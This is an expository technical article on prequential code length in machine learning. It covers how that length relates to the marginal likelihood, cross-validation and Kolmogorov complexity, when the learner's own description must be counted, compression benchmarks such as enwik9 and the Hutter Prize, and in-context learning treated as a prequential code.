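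*On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* (Fong and Holmes, 2019) connects the marginal likelihood to cross-validation, a more common way of estimating generalisation. Leave-p-out cross-validation holds out p of the n items, fits the model to the others, scores it on the held-out items, and repeats this for every choice of p items. Fong and Holmes prove that the log marginal likelihood equals the sum of the average scores per item for p = 1, 2, …, n. This follows from averaging the code length over every ordering of the dataset. The i-th term becomes the average loss on a held-out item over all training sets of i − 1 items, which is the leave-p-out score for p = n − i + 1. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (Mattei, 2019) describes the same result as cross-validation in which the number of held-out items is chosen uniformly at random.

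A Bayesian model of exchangeable items, whose order carries no information, has the same total loss for every ordering, so one pass gives the exact sum. Fong and Holmes also prove that the logarithmic score is the only one with this property. A neural network's code length changes with the order, but the averaging argument still applies. The code length from one run on shuffled data is therefore a noisy estimate of the network's cross-validation loss, summed over all held-out sizes.

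### Should the early losses count?

In practice, cross-validation usually holds out a small part of the data, so the model it scores has trained on nearly as many items as the final model. The sum over all held-out sizes instead gives models with almost no training the same weight as models trained on nearly all the data. Fong and Holmes note that a tenth of the terms come from predictions that use, on average, less than 5% of the data.

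Fong and Holmes show the effect with 100 points scattered around a sloping line. When the prior allowed the slope to be almost anything (a standard deviation of 100), a model with no slope had a higher log marginal likelihood than the correct model, −158.8 against −160.8, because the wide prior made the correct model's first few predictions poor. They suggest a preparatory phase, in which the model trains on some of the data before scoring begins. With the first 10% of the data reserved for this, the correct model scored higher, −150.9 against −153.8 on the same scale.

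Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) take the objection further in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*. The marginal likelihood is the probability that a model would generate the training data from its prior. But someone choosing a model to use wants to know how well it will predict new data after training, which depends on the posterior. They accept the marginal likelihood for comparing fixed hypotheses, such as rival explanations of Mercury's orbit, but argue that it can mislead someone choosing between trained models, even when the prior is reasonable.

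In one experiment, Lotfi and colleagues generated 100 noisy points from a sum of sine and cosine waves with nine frequencies, then compared a model with all nine frequencies to one with only the lowest three. The nine-frequency model fitted the true function much better, and it predicted the next point better once it had about 50 points. But its log marginal likelihood was much lower, 28.9 against 53.8, and on longer samples it stayed lower until n = 297. This is the catch-up phenomenon again, and the prior partly caused it. When they gave the nine-frequency model a prior that expected weaker waves at higher frequencies, as in the true source, it did well at both small and large sample sizes.

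Their remedy is the conditional marginal likelihood, which leaves out the first m − 1 terms:

Σ log p(item i | items before i), summing over i = m, …, n.

With m = 85 and an average over 200 orderings, the nine-frequency model scored 28.9 and the three-frequency model 11.45. The same change reverses the ranking of A and B at 300 items. Without the first 30 items, A's code is 56.3 bits and B's is 49.9.

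Dropping the early terms has drawbacks. The result depends on the choice of m, and it measures the code length of the later items given the earlier ones rather than of the whole dataset. Tuning a model to maximise the conditional score can also overfit the held-out items, as Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge.

The early losses can also distinguish between models whose later losses are almost equal. Bornschein and colleagues made colour images by superimposing three handwritten digits, one each in red, green and blue, and used the red digit as the label. They trained one network on the red channel alone, another on red and green, and a third on all three. After 100,000 training examples, the networks' held-out performance was too similar to show clearly which was best. But the code for the red-only network was about 300 nats (433 bits) shorter, mainly because of the first 2,000 examples, when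 the other networks were still learning to ignore the irrelevant digits.

The early terms belong in a comparison of how efficiently learners use data, and any code for the whole dataset must include them. A held-out loss or the conditional score is a more direct measure for choosing a network to use after training on all n items.

### Rankings that change with dataset size

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, found the same dependence on dataset size in neural networks. They were comparing representations, which are ways of turning raw inputs into lists of numbers, by training a small classifier on each and measuring the code length of the labels. For MNIST digits they used the raw pixels, the features of a network trained on CIFAR-10, and the compressed output of an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct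 its inputs. These are their results, converted from nats to bits:

| Representation | Code for 60 labels | Code for 31,936 labels | Surplus description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 features | 177 | 3,124 | 376 |
| Raw pixels | 213 | 7,216 | 2,650 |
| Autoencoder | 135 | 7,067 | over 2,459 |

The autoencoder had the shortest code with 60 labels, but the CIFAR-10 features had the shortest with 31,936. At the larger size, the autoencoder's code was still slightly shorter than that of the raw pixels, although its latest loss was higher (0.13 nats per label against 0.10). Similarly, among the layers of the language model ELMo, the lowest had the shortest code for parts of speech on 461 examples, but the middle layer had by far the shortest on 474,838.

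Whitney and colleagues also give a case in which the reversal is easy to calculate. Each input is a string of d random bits, and its label indicates whether the number of 1s in certain fixed but unknown positions is odd. One representation is the string itself, and the other is a copy of the label that is wrong a fraction α of the time. Given the strings, a learner that solves the linear equations needs one bit to encode each label it cannot yet deduce, or d bits in total. Given the noisy copies and α = 0.1, it needs 0.47 bits per label indefinitely. With d = 100, the strings allow perfect prediction soon after 100 examples, but their total code becomes shorter than that of the noisy copies only after about 213.

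To remove the dependence on n, Whitney and colleagues propose fixing the quality of prediction instead of the amount of data. The user chooses a tolerance ε, the loss that counts as solving the task. The surplus description length is the area of the learning curve above that level:

Σ max(0, ℓ(k) − ε), summed over all training sizes k.

If the loss curve never rises, adding data doesn't change the sum once the loss reaches ε. If the data run out before then, the calculation gives only a lower bound, as for the autoencoder in the table, where ε was 0.1 nats (0.14 bits). Whitney and colleagues suggest setting ε to the validation loss of a large model trained on the raw data. They also define a simpler measure, the ε sample complexity, which is the number of examples the learner needs to reach a loss of ε.

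Which learner has the smaller surplus depends on the tolerance ε. With a tolerance of 0.25 bits, learner A has a surplus of 2.6 bits and learner B has a surplus of 37.8 bits. With a tolerance of 0.15 bits, B's surplus is 48.8 bits, while A's is infinite because its loss never falls below 0.2 bits.

The surplus can grow without limit when it is measured relative to the entropy of the labels, although Whitney and colleagues describe it as bounded when they first define it this way. For example, B's surplus over its floor of 0.1 bits is 10 + 10/2 + 10/3 + …, which grows without limit, so ε has to be above the floor. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* defines a version that doesn't need a chosen tolerance or unlimited data. It subtracts n times the final model's test loss from the prequential code length. This compares the average loss during training with the final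 model's loss, so the result can be negative if the final model is worse than the average.

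## Why is the code length an upper bound on the dataset's Kolmogorov complexity?

The length of any program that prints the labels Y from the inputs X is an upper bound on K(Y|X), the length of the shortest such program. In a prequential code, the receiver follows a procedure that turns a message into the labels. To prove the bound, we write that procedure and the message as a single program and count its bits.

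### Building the program

The program has three parts, placed end to end:

1. A decoder, which is the same for every dataset and every learner. It contains the rules of arithmetic decoding and a loop that runs the learner.
2. A description of the learner T, which is the shortest program that takes the inputs and the labels so far and computes a probability for each possible next label. Its length is K(T).
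3. The message, which is the arithmetic code for the labels. Its length is at most L_preq(Y|X;T) + 2 bits.

The decoder follows the receiver's steps until it has a label for every input, then prints the labels. It uses the same probabilities as the sender, so the labels are correct.

A self-delimiting program also has to mark its own end. The decoder has a fixed length, and the description of T is self-delimiting by definition. The decoder can identify the last label by counting the inputs, and it stops reading the message once the digits so far determine that label, whatever digits might follow.

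Adding up the three lengths gives

K(Y|X) ≤ L_preq(Y|X;T) + K(T) + c.

The constant c covers the decoder and the two extra bits of arithmetic coding. It depends on the programming language, but not on the data or the learner.

A dataset without separate inputs, such as a text, gives the decoder nothing to count, so the program must also contain the number of items:

K(D) ≤ L_preq(D;T) + K(T) + K(n) + c.

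This extra term is tiny. We can write n as a short header that gives its number of binary digits, followed by the digits themselves. If we write the header in binary, with each header digit written twice and 01 at the end, the total is 28 bits for n = 50,000 and 42 bits for n = 1 billion.

Some papers omit K(T). Elmoznino and colleagues state the inequality as L_preq(D;T) ≥ K(D) in their main text, then explain that the learner needs encoding too and add K(T) in an appendix. Without that term, the code length bounds only K(D|T), the complexity of the data for someone who already has the learner. Their derivation also wrongly treats the complexity of the data together with the trained model as equal to K(D|T) + K(T). That sum is only an upper bound, because the data and the learner determine the trained model, but the data and the model may not be enough to determine the learner. The final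 inequality is still correct.

### The bound holds for every individual dataset

Blier and Ollivier state that they do not assume the data come from a "true" distribution, and the proof doesn't need one, because the program prints the right labels whether or not one exists. The items may be dependent, the source may change halfway through, or someone may have chosen the labels to confuse the learner. A poor match between learner and data makes the code longer, but the bound still holds.

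The complexity bound is a stronger guarantee than the one for generalisation, which requires independent items. It still holds when a photograph is repeated, because a dataset with repetitions really does have a shorter description.

The order of the items matters. If the learner shuffles them with a pseudorandom generator, the program can repeat the shuffle by storing the seed, which takes perhaps 32 bits. If a researcher shuffles 50,000 items using physical randomness and then wants a bound for the original order, the program must contain the permutation. There are 50,000! possible permutations, so a typical one takes about 708 kbits to write down, more than 15 times the 45.3 kbits that Blier and Ollivier needed for the CIFAR-10 labels.

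### The learner must be a fixed, computable procedure

The program works only if the same past data always lead to the same probabilities after a finite amount of computation. A rule such as "train until the training loss reaches zero" can fail because the loss may never reach zero, and the decoder would then never reach the next label. "Train for one hour" gives more steps on a faster computer, so the program must contain the number of steps instead. An engineer who lowers the learning rate after seeing the loss jump uses only past data, but the decoder cannot reproduce that decision, so the program must contain the new rate and the step at which it takes effect. The proof fails without these corrections, which add few bits.

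Random choices are allowed if they come from a pseudorandom generator whose seed is part of T. However, fixing the seed does not make neural network training reproducible. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, list several reasons:

- Computers round the result of each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digits. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware.
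- Some chips compute a × b + c with one rounding, and others with two.
- Some chips treat numbers very close to zero as exactly zero.
- The same seed gives different random numbers on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU.
- Data loaders often change the order of the batches when the number of GPUs changes.

A computation is deterministic if it gives the same result every time on one machine, and bitwise reproducible if it gives exactly the same result on different kinds of hardware. Determinism is enough for the complexity bound, because a single idealised computer runs the whole program. The description of T must specify how that machine orders its additions and rounds its results. If the order of additions varies from run to run, the past data alone do not determine the probabilities, and the program would have to contain a record of every order that affected a result.

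Small differences matter because training amplifies them. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports an experiment in which training runs differed only in one first-layer weight, changed by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows. The resulting models varied about as much as with other sources of randomness, such as different initial weights.

The encoder and decoder can compute different probabilities even when the model has stopped training. In *The Invocation Bottleneck in LLM-Based Lossless Compression* (2026), the encoder has the complete text and can evaluate many positions in one pass, while the decoder must evaluate them one at a time, and the two schedules can round differently. The same mismatch affects a training log, because the logged loss comes from processing whole batches, while a receiver would have to decode each batch token by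 token.

*Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (Adler and Tang, 2026) describes a coder that tolerates small mismatches between the encoder's and decoder's model outputs. It shows that if no logit differs by more than ε between the two machines, the probability of any event differs by at most ε/2. The encoder can therefore send some extra bits so that both sides agree on a common, rounded probability, and any bound must include those bits. This works for a fixed language model, whose mismatch can stay small. It is less suitable for a prequential learner, because the mismatch would grow as the two copies kept training from slightly different weights.

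A whole training run can be reproduced exactly, but training this way is slower. Donaghy and colleagues trained a language model with 1.61 billion parameters so that anyone can repeat any training step on a different kind of processor and get identical bits. On 48 GPUs, their software processed about 217,000 tokens per second, compared with 1.14 million for an optimised conventional version. The slowdown may be shrinking. *CertiSum* (2026) describes training with four-bit numbers and exact sums, so the order of addition makes no difference. This method gives identical results on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs and is often faster than ordinary 16-bit training.

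Most published code lengths come from software without these safeguards. They are still good estimates, because rounding differences barely change an individual loss, and a reproducible version of the same learner would probably give a total as close to the published one as a run with another seed would. Strictly speaking, though, only the reproducible version's total is a bound.

### Predictions must not depend on labels still to come

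When the decoder is about to decode label i, the only labels it has are 1 to i − 1. Any other information about the labels that affects the prediction must be in the program, where it adds to the code length. Choosing among M options after looking at the labels adds log₂ M bits.

Blier and Ollivier do this accounting correctly. In one variant of their code, they train on the labels already sent, record the loss on the next block after each epoch, and encode that block with the best of up to ten versions of the network. The sender must also transmit which version was used, which takes about 3.3 bits per block, or 43 bits for their thirteen networks. Similarly, a sender who fits a temperature, a number that scales the network's confidence, to the block being encoded must transmit that temperature.

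Leaving out the bits needed to specify the chosen stopping times makes little difference with thirteen blocks, but it can invalidate the bound when the blocks are small. Suppose there are ten classes and someone chooses the best of ten stopping times separately for each label. Each choice carries up to 3.3 bits, as much information as a label can. If the network predicted a different class at each stopping time, choosing the right time would reveal the label, and the reported code length could be close to zero for any set of labels.

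When the bound is for K(Y|X), the learner may use all the inputs before predicting any labels, because the receiver has them from the start. For example, it may subtract the average image of the full dataset, or train on all the images without their labels. Neither is allowed in a code for the images themselves, because the receiver doesn't have them yet. Similarly, a language model's predictions must not depend on later tokens in the same batch. Transformers ensure this with a mask that hides later positions. A faulty mask would produce very low losses that no decoder could reproduce, because the decoder wouldn't have the later tokens.

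Researchers can test for leaks by running the whole procedure on random labels. Blier and Ollivier's result about random labels implies that if the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels were replaced with uniformly random ones, any code fixed beforehand would need at least 166,075 bits, 21 fewer than the uniform code, except with a probability below one in a million. A lower total would therefore be strong evidence of a leak. When Blier and Ollivier trained a network on randomly labelled MNIST digits with their variational code, the code length settled at that of the uniform code, as expected.

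This test can miss label information that the learner already holds. A network that had seen the real CIFAR-10 labels during earlier training would still pass, because that training wouldn't help it predict random labels. To account for its advantage on the real labels, K(T) has to include the information the network kept from that training.

### The losses must come from probabilities over a finite set

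Log-loss corresponds to a code length only if the probabilities of the possible outcomes add up to at most 1. Some classifiers give each class its own yes-or-no probability, and these need not add up to 1. Such a network could give all ten classes a probability of 0.99. Its log-loss would be 0.0145 bits per label, or about 725 bits for 50,000 images, whatever their labels. No code could achieve this for every labelling, because there are 10^50,000 possible labellings and fewer than 2^726 messages of up to 725 bits.

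The probabilities must also be above zero for every outcome that occurs, because otherwise the code length is infinite and gives no useful bound. The coder in *The Invocation Bottleneck in LLM-Based Lossless Compression* converts the model's scores into whole-number frequencies that sum to 2^24, so its probabilities sum to exactly 1. The smallest frequency is 1, so any token the coder can encode takes at most 24 bits.

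Training can use other objectives, such as a loss that gives rare classes extra weight, provided that the code length is the sum of the unweighted log-losses. Squared error, the usual loss for predicting continuous quantities, does not give a bound directly, because Kolmogorov complexity applies only to data with a stated precision. No program can print a real number with infinitely many digits. To encode a neural network's activations, *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) proposes rounding the values and replacing the normal distribution with a discrete one, such as the Skellam distribution, which gives probabilities to whole numbers.

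Suppose a model predicts a person's height with a normal distribution whose standard deviation is 0.1 metres, and the prediction is wrong by 0.1 metres. The probability density at the true height is 2.42 per metre, and minus its base-2 logarithm is −1.3. This can't be a number of bits, and it changes with the units. In millimetres, the density is 0.00242 and the result is 8.7. To get a real code length, we multiply the density by the width Δ of the rounding interval, which gives the approximate probability of the rounded value. For an error e and standard deviation σ, the cost in bits is

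e² / (2σ² ln 2) + log₂(σ√(2π)) − log₂ Δ.

The height then takes 5.4 bits to encode to the nearest centimetre and 8.7 bits to the nearest millimetre, whatever units we express it in. If σ and Δ are the same for all models, the model with the smallest total squared error gives the shortest code. We can therefore rank models by squared error alone, but we need to choose σ and Δ to bound the complexity of the data.

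### Every item must count once, before the learner trains on it

The program prints every item, so the code length must include the loss on each item exactly once, measured before the learner trained on that item. The bound therefore doesn't hold for a sum that uses losses from later epochs, or for one that leaves out the early items, such as the conditional marginal likelihood.

Researchers sometimes estimate code lengths without encoding any one dataset. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* draws separate random subsets for each training size, ten for sizes up to 500 and three for larger sizes, and computes the code length from the average loss at each size. Elmoznino and colleagues also draw a new sample for each training size and average over 15 seeds. Averaging reduces noise and gives a good estimate of the average code length for datasets of that kind. But the total does not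 bound the complexity of a particular dataset, because the networks were not trained on successive portions of one dataset and a receiver could not use them to decode it.

Averaging code lengths over seeds alone still gives a valid upper bound if every run encodes the same items and K(T) includes the seeds. Suppose S runs give the full set of labels the probabilities P₁, …, P_S. A program can contain all the seeds and use the mean of these probabilities, which is a valid probability for the labels. Since log-loss is convex, the code length under the mean probability is at most the mean of the S code lengths, so the published average is also an upper bound.

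### Labels or the whole dataset?

For supervised learning, the bound applies to the labels given the inputs, not to the dataset as a whole. The CIFAR-10 images contain 3,072 values of eight bits each, so all 50,000 take 1.23 billion bits in raw form, about 27,000 times the 45.3 kbits for the labels. A short label code therefore doesn't make CIFAR-10 a simple dataset. To bound the complexity of images and labels together, we can put a program that prints the images before the one that prints the labels:

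K(X,Y) ≤ K(X) + K(Y|X) + c.

Any image compressor gives an upper bound on the first term. Yang and colleagues leave out the inputs because the learner's task is to predict labels from images, not to model the images.

A language model's code length covers its whole dataset, because the model predicts each token and then uses it as input for later predictions. But the code length is for tokens, so to print the original text the program also needs the table that turns tokens back into characters, and K(T) has to include that table.

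### A long code does not show that the data are complex

A short code that includes a description of the learner proves that a dataset is simple, but a long code may only mean that the learner missed the pattern. Suppose someone sorts an image collection into ten classes of 5,000 and then shuffles it using a pseudorandom generator with a 32-bit seed. A short program can list the labels in sorted order and repeat the shuffle, without looking at the images. K(Y|X) is then tiny, even if the images are hard to classify and a network that learns from them needs a long code.

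The code length can far exceed the Kolmogorov complexity when the data are pseudorandom. A generator can stretch a 256-bit seed into a million binary digits that look random, and the complexity of those digits is at most 256 bits plus the length of the generator. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a cryptographically secure generator, no model that runs in polynomial time (a standard definition of feasible computation) can encode the output in noticeably fewer bits than listing it directly. A feasible learner's code length will therefore be about a million bits.

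Finzi and colleagues also use cellular automata to demonstrate the problem. A cellular automaton is a row of cells that are each on or off, and at every step a fixed rule sets each cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, so eight bits identify one. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, given a random starting row. The loss quickly fell to its minimum for rule 15, but did not improve at all for rule 30. A few lines of code would compute every final row exactly from its starting row, so the complexity of the final rows given the starting rows hardly grows with the size of the dataset. For rule 30, however, the prequential code length grows in proportion to the size of the dataset.

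So a longer code for one dataset than for another doesn't prove that the first is more complex, even with the same learner. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that any set of axioms has a limit, L, above which it can't prove a lower bound on the complexity of a particular string. Finzi and colleagues put L at no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines. The axioms therefore couldn't prove that the CIFAR-10 labels have a complexity of even a quarter of the 45.3 kbits in Blier and Ollivier's code.

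Complexity can be bounded from below when the data come from a known random source, but the bound holds with high probability and is not guaranteed for a particular string. An example is the result about random labels, which assumes that the labels came from fair random draws. Without such an assumption about the source, a prequential code length gives only an upper bound on the data's complexity.

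## How many bits does the learner itself cost?

For any dataset, someone can write a learner with a prequential code length of zero. The program contains the dataset and gives each correct next item a probability of 1, so each item adds −log₂ 1 = 0 bits, even if the items are coin tosses.

The upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity still holds for this learner because the bound includes K(T), the length of the shortest program for T. Running the learner and writing down its predictions recovers the dataset, so K(T) is at least K(D) minus the few bits needed to describe the decoder and the number of items. Without K(T), the code length bounds only K(D|T), which is close to zero for this learner, whatever the data.

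A learner that stores only part of the data gains just as little. Suppose a CIFAR-10 network includes a list of the 1,000 training images it predicts worst, with their labels. The labels take 3.3 kbits, and specifying which 1,000 of the 50,000 images they belong to takes another 7.1 kbits. The list shortens the total code length only if the network would otherwise have needed an average of more than 10.4 bits for each of these labels, which corresponds to giving the correct class a probability below about 1 in 1,300.

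The main text of Elmoznino and colleagues gives the inequality without the correction, as L_preq(D;T) ≥ K(D), which is therefore false for a learner that contains its dataset. In their appendix they argue that it still holds for simple learners, because K(T) ≈ 0 if the algorithm is a short program like stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train a network. Whether K(T) is negligible depends on how many bits the data take.

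### Small label sets

Blier and Ollivier encode the MNIST labels in 4.10 kbits, which is 512 bytes, or about six and a half lines of plain text at 80 characters each. Few training scripts are that short, and theirs has to define a convolutional network, an optimiser and a retraining schedule.

The length of the script also depends on the programming language. In a language with convolutions and optimisers built in, a compressed script might take 1.5 kB. Existing software suggests a much higher figure. The program tensorflow-compress, which predicts text with a recurrent neural network, has a decompressor that takes 55,283 bytes when zipped, and that is far too small to include the TensorFlow library it runs on. Its developer had little reason to shorten it, since the compressed text takes 113.5 million bytes. Adding each figure to Blier and Ollivier's code lengths gives these bounds:

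| Description of the learner | MNIST labels | CIFAR-10 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 4.1 kbits | 45.3 kbits |
| 1.5 kB | 16.1 kbits | 57.3 kbits |
| 55.3 kB | 446 kbits | 488 kbits |
| Plain list of labels, no learner | 199 kbits | 166 kbits |

With the 1.5 kB script, the learner accounts for three quarters of the MNIST bound. With the larger program, both bounds exceed the size of a list of the labels. The bounds are smaller than that list only if the learner and decoder together fit into 24.4 kB for MNIST and 15.1 kB for CIFAR-10. A careful programmer could probably meet both limits, but K(T) would still be several times the MNIST code length.

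### When K(T) cancels

K(T) matters much less when the two learners being compared share most of their code. If a short edit turns learner A into learner B, K(T_B) is at most K(T_A) plus the length of the edit and a small constant. In Bornschein, Li and Hutter's experiment with coloured digits, the network given only the red digit had a code 433 bits shorter than the other networks'. Specifying which colour channels to use takes two or three bits, so its total is still shorter when K(T) is included.

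This is why researchers can rank architectures or training settings by L_preq alone. They can't do this when one learner includes something large that the other lacks, such as a dictionary or a set of trained weights.

### The price of choosing in hindsight

Researchers rarely commit to one configuration before they see any results. Suppose they try all 540 combinations of six learning rates, five widths, three depths, three batch sizes and two optimisers, then report the shortest code length. The program must contain the index of the winning combination, which takes log₂ 540 ≈ 9.1 bits, plus the few lines that define the grid.

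The 9.1 bits needed to specify one of the 540 learners offset the advantage of picking a lucky one. If the labels are uniformly random, a learner fixed in advance has a probability of at most 2^(−k) of saving more than k bits over the uniform code. The probability that at least one of the 540 does so is at most 540 × 2^(−k), or about 2^(−(k − 9.1)). Even the best of the 540 therefore has less than a one-in-a-million chance of saving more than 30 bits on random labels.

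The sender can also avoid specifying which learner is best. If both parties run all 540 learners and give each possible set of labels the average of the learners' probabilities for it, the code is at most 9.1 bits longer than the best learner's. The decoder then needs about 540 times as much computation, but Kolmogorov complexity does not include computation.

K(T) depends only on the length of the final description. A network design that thousands of researchers reached through years of trial and error on CIFAR-10 has the same K(T) as if one of them had guessed it on the first day. Specifying the best of 1,000 random seeds takes 10 bits, and specifying 20 settings to three significant digits each takes about 200. The number of bits becomes large when the choice involves millions of weights.

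### Compression contests count the decompressor

Matt Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs by how well they compress enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 text dump of the English Wikipedia. The score is the size of the compressed file plus the size of a zip archive containing the decompressor. Writing enwik9 into the learner would not improve the score, because the archive would then have to contain the text.

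In March 2026 the leader was NNCP, a compressor by Fabrice Bellard whose neural network learns from the text as it encodes it. The compressed file takes 106,632,363 bytes and the decompressor 628,955, so the learner is 0.6% of the 107,261,318-byte total. On enwik8, the first 100 million bytes of the same text, it would be 4%.

A newer entry has beaten that score by including some weights trained in advance. *tufazip* (Tommy He, 2026) describes a transformer with 163 million parameters that starts from a smaller model with 34 million. The smaller model takes 4.33 MB when rounded to about one bit per weight. Its two trained layers supply the starting weights for all twelve layers of the large model, which then keeps learning from the text. Including the smaller model reduces the total size only if it shortens the compressed text by more than 4.33 MB. Sending the large model's fully trained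 weights would take 163 MB at one byte each, more than the whole compressed file.

The total for tufazip, including the decoder and the starting weights, is 105,388,353 bytes, which took second place on the benchmark on 7 September 2026. Downing (2026) reports in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* that by November a dozen hybrid compressors could beat it, although none relies on a neural network alone. Downing adds that compressing or decompressing the file with tufazip takes about a week on two Nvidia B200 GPUs.

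K(enwik9) is at most 843 million bits, or 0.84 bits per byte of text. This count excludes the operating system and standard libraries, which act as the universal computer in the definition of K.

The Hutter Prize uses the same file but limits programs to less than 10 GB of memory and 50 hours, and each new record must improve on the last by at least 1%. The prize's page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, lists the best total as 110,793,128 bytes, from September 2024. Orav and Knoll, in *fx2-cmix*, divide this into 441,463 bytes for the compressor and 110,351,665 for an archive that unpacks itself. The complexity bound only has to count the archive, since running it prints enwik9, and Mahoney's benchmark also lists the program at the archive's size.

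Under the Hutter Prize rules, entrants may tune a program to enwik9 so closely that it fails on every other file. The bound on that one file still holds because the archive's size includes the tuning, but the total is a poor guide to how well the program would compress other text. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, suspects that recent entries are overfit to enwik9, and asks whether they learn syntax and meaning or only formatting.

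Prize submissions have also begun to include weights trained in advance. One submission, *cmix-obias*, contains 23,002 bytes of them, or about 11,500 weights at 16 bits each.

### Pretrained models as learners

K(T) is usually the largest term when the learner is a pretrained language model. Bellard's *ts_zip* uses a model with 169 million parameters, trained mostly on English. It reduces enwik8 to 13.8 MB, which is smaller than NNCP's 14.9 MB. But a commenter in Hacker News' *Fabrice Bellard's TS Zip (2024)* thread pointed out that the ts_zip package is 159 MB, which is larger than enwik8 before compression. The table compares totals for enwik9, with xz, a widely used general-purpose compressor, as a baseline:

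| Compressor | Compressed enwik9 | Decompressor and weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| xz | 197.3 MB | 0.04 MB | 197.4 MB |
| ts_zip | 135.4 MB | 159.2 MB | 294.7 MB |
| NNCP | 106.6 MB | 0.6 MB | 107.3 MB |
| tufazip | 101.1 MB or less | 4.3 MB or more | 105.4 MB |

At these rates ts_zip saves 62 MB per gigabyte compared with xz, so it would have to compress about 2.6 GB of similar text to offset the size of its package. It also compresses enwik9 less well than NNCP, even when the package is excluded. NNCP starts untrained, but a billion bytes is enough for it to overtake a small model pretrained on other data.

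Better pretrained models compress text into smaller files, but the total is larger once their weights are counted. Tacconelli (2026) reports that a compressor called Nacrith reduces enwik8 to about 11.7 MB using about 500 MB of weights, so the total is more than five times the size of the original file. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up 140 GB. Even if it could encode text in zero bits, it would have to compress about 700 GB of text before the total, weights included, was smaller than xz's output.

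Not all papers count the weights. Elmoznino and colleagues point out that two earlier studies left out the size of the models when claiming that learned models compress better than gzip or JPEG. Delétang and colleagues counted the weights in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2024) and were therefore more cautious about the advantage of large models.

The file size of the weights is only an upper bound on their contribution to K(T). They may compress well, as tufazip's one bit per weight suggests. A program can also recompute the weights from the training script and data, if that is shorter. For a model trained on trillions of words it isn't, because the program would have to contain those words.

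A bound on K(D) must count the weights, but a test of prediction requires only that the learner has never seen the data. Tacconelli also ran Nacrith on a document published after its model's training cutoff and compressed it to 0.723 bits per byte. The model can't have memorised that document, so the result is fair evidence of how well it predicts new text. The result bounds the document's complexity only for someone who already has the 500 MB of weights. Because enwik8 has been public for two decades, results on it are doubtful evidence even of prediction unless the developer knows that the training data left it out.

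### In-context learning as a prequential code

Through in-context learning, a pretrained language model can learn a new task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Elmoznino and colleagues show that in-context learning is a prequential code in which the learner is the network's forward pass, a single run of the network over its input.

The dataset is a sequence of examples in the prompt. As the network processes the first t − 1 examples, its activations encode a rule for predicting the next one. Its weights φ stay fixed and determine how it gets from examples to a rule. The activations therefore act as the trained model, and the weights are part of the learner T_φ. The sum of the network's log-losses on each next example is L_preq(D;T_φ).

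Training a sequence model to predict the next item lowers this sum over many sequences. For M datasets, the training objective is

L_preq(D¹;T_φ) + … + L_preq(Dᴹ;T_φ) ≥ K(D¹|T_φ) + … + K(Dᴹ|T_φ).

Elmoznino and colleagues use many datasets because a model trained on only one could memorise it. Their formula is correct as printed, since every complexity on the right is defined for a receiver that already has the learner. To bound the complexity of the whole collection, we add K(T_φ) once, which is K(T_φ)/M for each of the M datasets. Their transformer has about 2.1 million weights in its layers, or 34 Mbits at 16 bits per weight. That is far too much for encoding one dataset of a few dozen examples, but spread over a million datasets it adds only 34 bits to each.

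In the paper's experiments, K(T_φ) is even smaller because the training datasets are artificial. A program can contain the random generator, its seed and the training script, and recompute the weights instead of storing them.

Three of the tasks have independent examples:

- In linear regression, the model predicts a number from three inputs. Each dataset has its own linear rule, with some noise.
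- In sinusoidal regression, the target is a sum of three sine waves. The frequencies are the same in every dataset, and only the amplitudes change.
- Mastermind, named after the code-breaking game, has a hidden code of eight digits from 1 to 6. Each example is a random guess with two labels: the number of digits that are right in both value and position, and the number that are right in value, wherever they stand.

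Elmoznino and colleagues tested every learner on new datasets from the same family. They measured squared error on the regression tasks, so the areas under those learning curves are not in bits. On Mastermind they used log-loss, so the areas are code lengths.

### A control that predicts examples it has already seen

To test whether predicting unseen items makes a difference, Elmoznino and colleagues trained a second model with the same architecture and loss. It only had to predict the label of an example already in its context, so it learned to minimise training error alone. An ordinary transformer could look up that label, so they had both models compress the context into a short vector. A separate small network then made the prediction from that vector and the input to be labelled.

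The two models were equally accurate when the context was long. With few examples, the model trained on unseen items did better on every task, slightly on linear regression and by more on the harder tasks. Another model, trained only on predictions in the second half of each sequence, had a longer code, which suggests that training on the early predictions teaches a model to learn from little data.

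Elmoznino and colleagues also replaced the small network with a polynomial, so the vector held the polynomial's coefficients. Given 15 noisy points from a straight line or a cubic curve, the control used high-degree terms to fit the noise. The other model produced simpler curves that were closer to the true ones.

The two training scripts differ by only a few lines, so K(T) cancels in the comparison, and the difference in performance must come from the training objective.

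### The comparison with gradient descent

Elmoznino and colleagues also compared in-context learning with a network they trained from random weights on each dataset, using SGD until the validation loss stopped improving. With few examples, in-context learning had the lower error on every task, even when they added regularisation to SGD, such as a penalty on large weights. With more data, SGD caught up, and on Mastermind it reached a lower error than in-context learning.

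They attribute the early advantage to an objective that directly rewards compression. But K(T) does not cancel in this comparison, and it offers a simpler explanation. The transformer had already trained on many datasets from the same family, so some of the bits that in-context learning saved on each dataset were already in its weights. Those weights could encode the frequencies of the sine waves, for instance, while the SGD network had to learn them from scratch from a handful of points.

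Elmoznino and colleagues suggest two reasons for the later disadvantage. The transformer has to store the rule it infers in its activations, which are far fewer than its weights. It also processes the data in a single forward pass, whereas SGD can run for as long as necessary.

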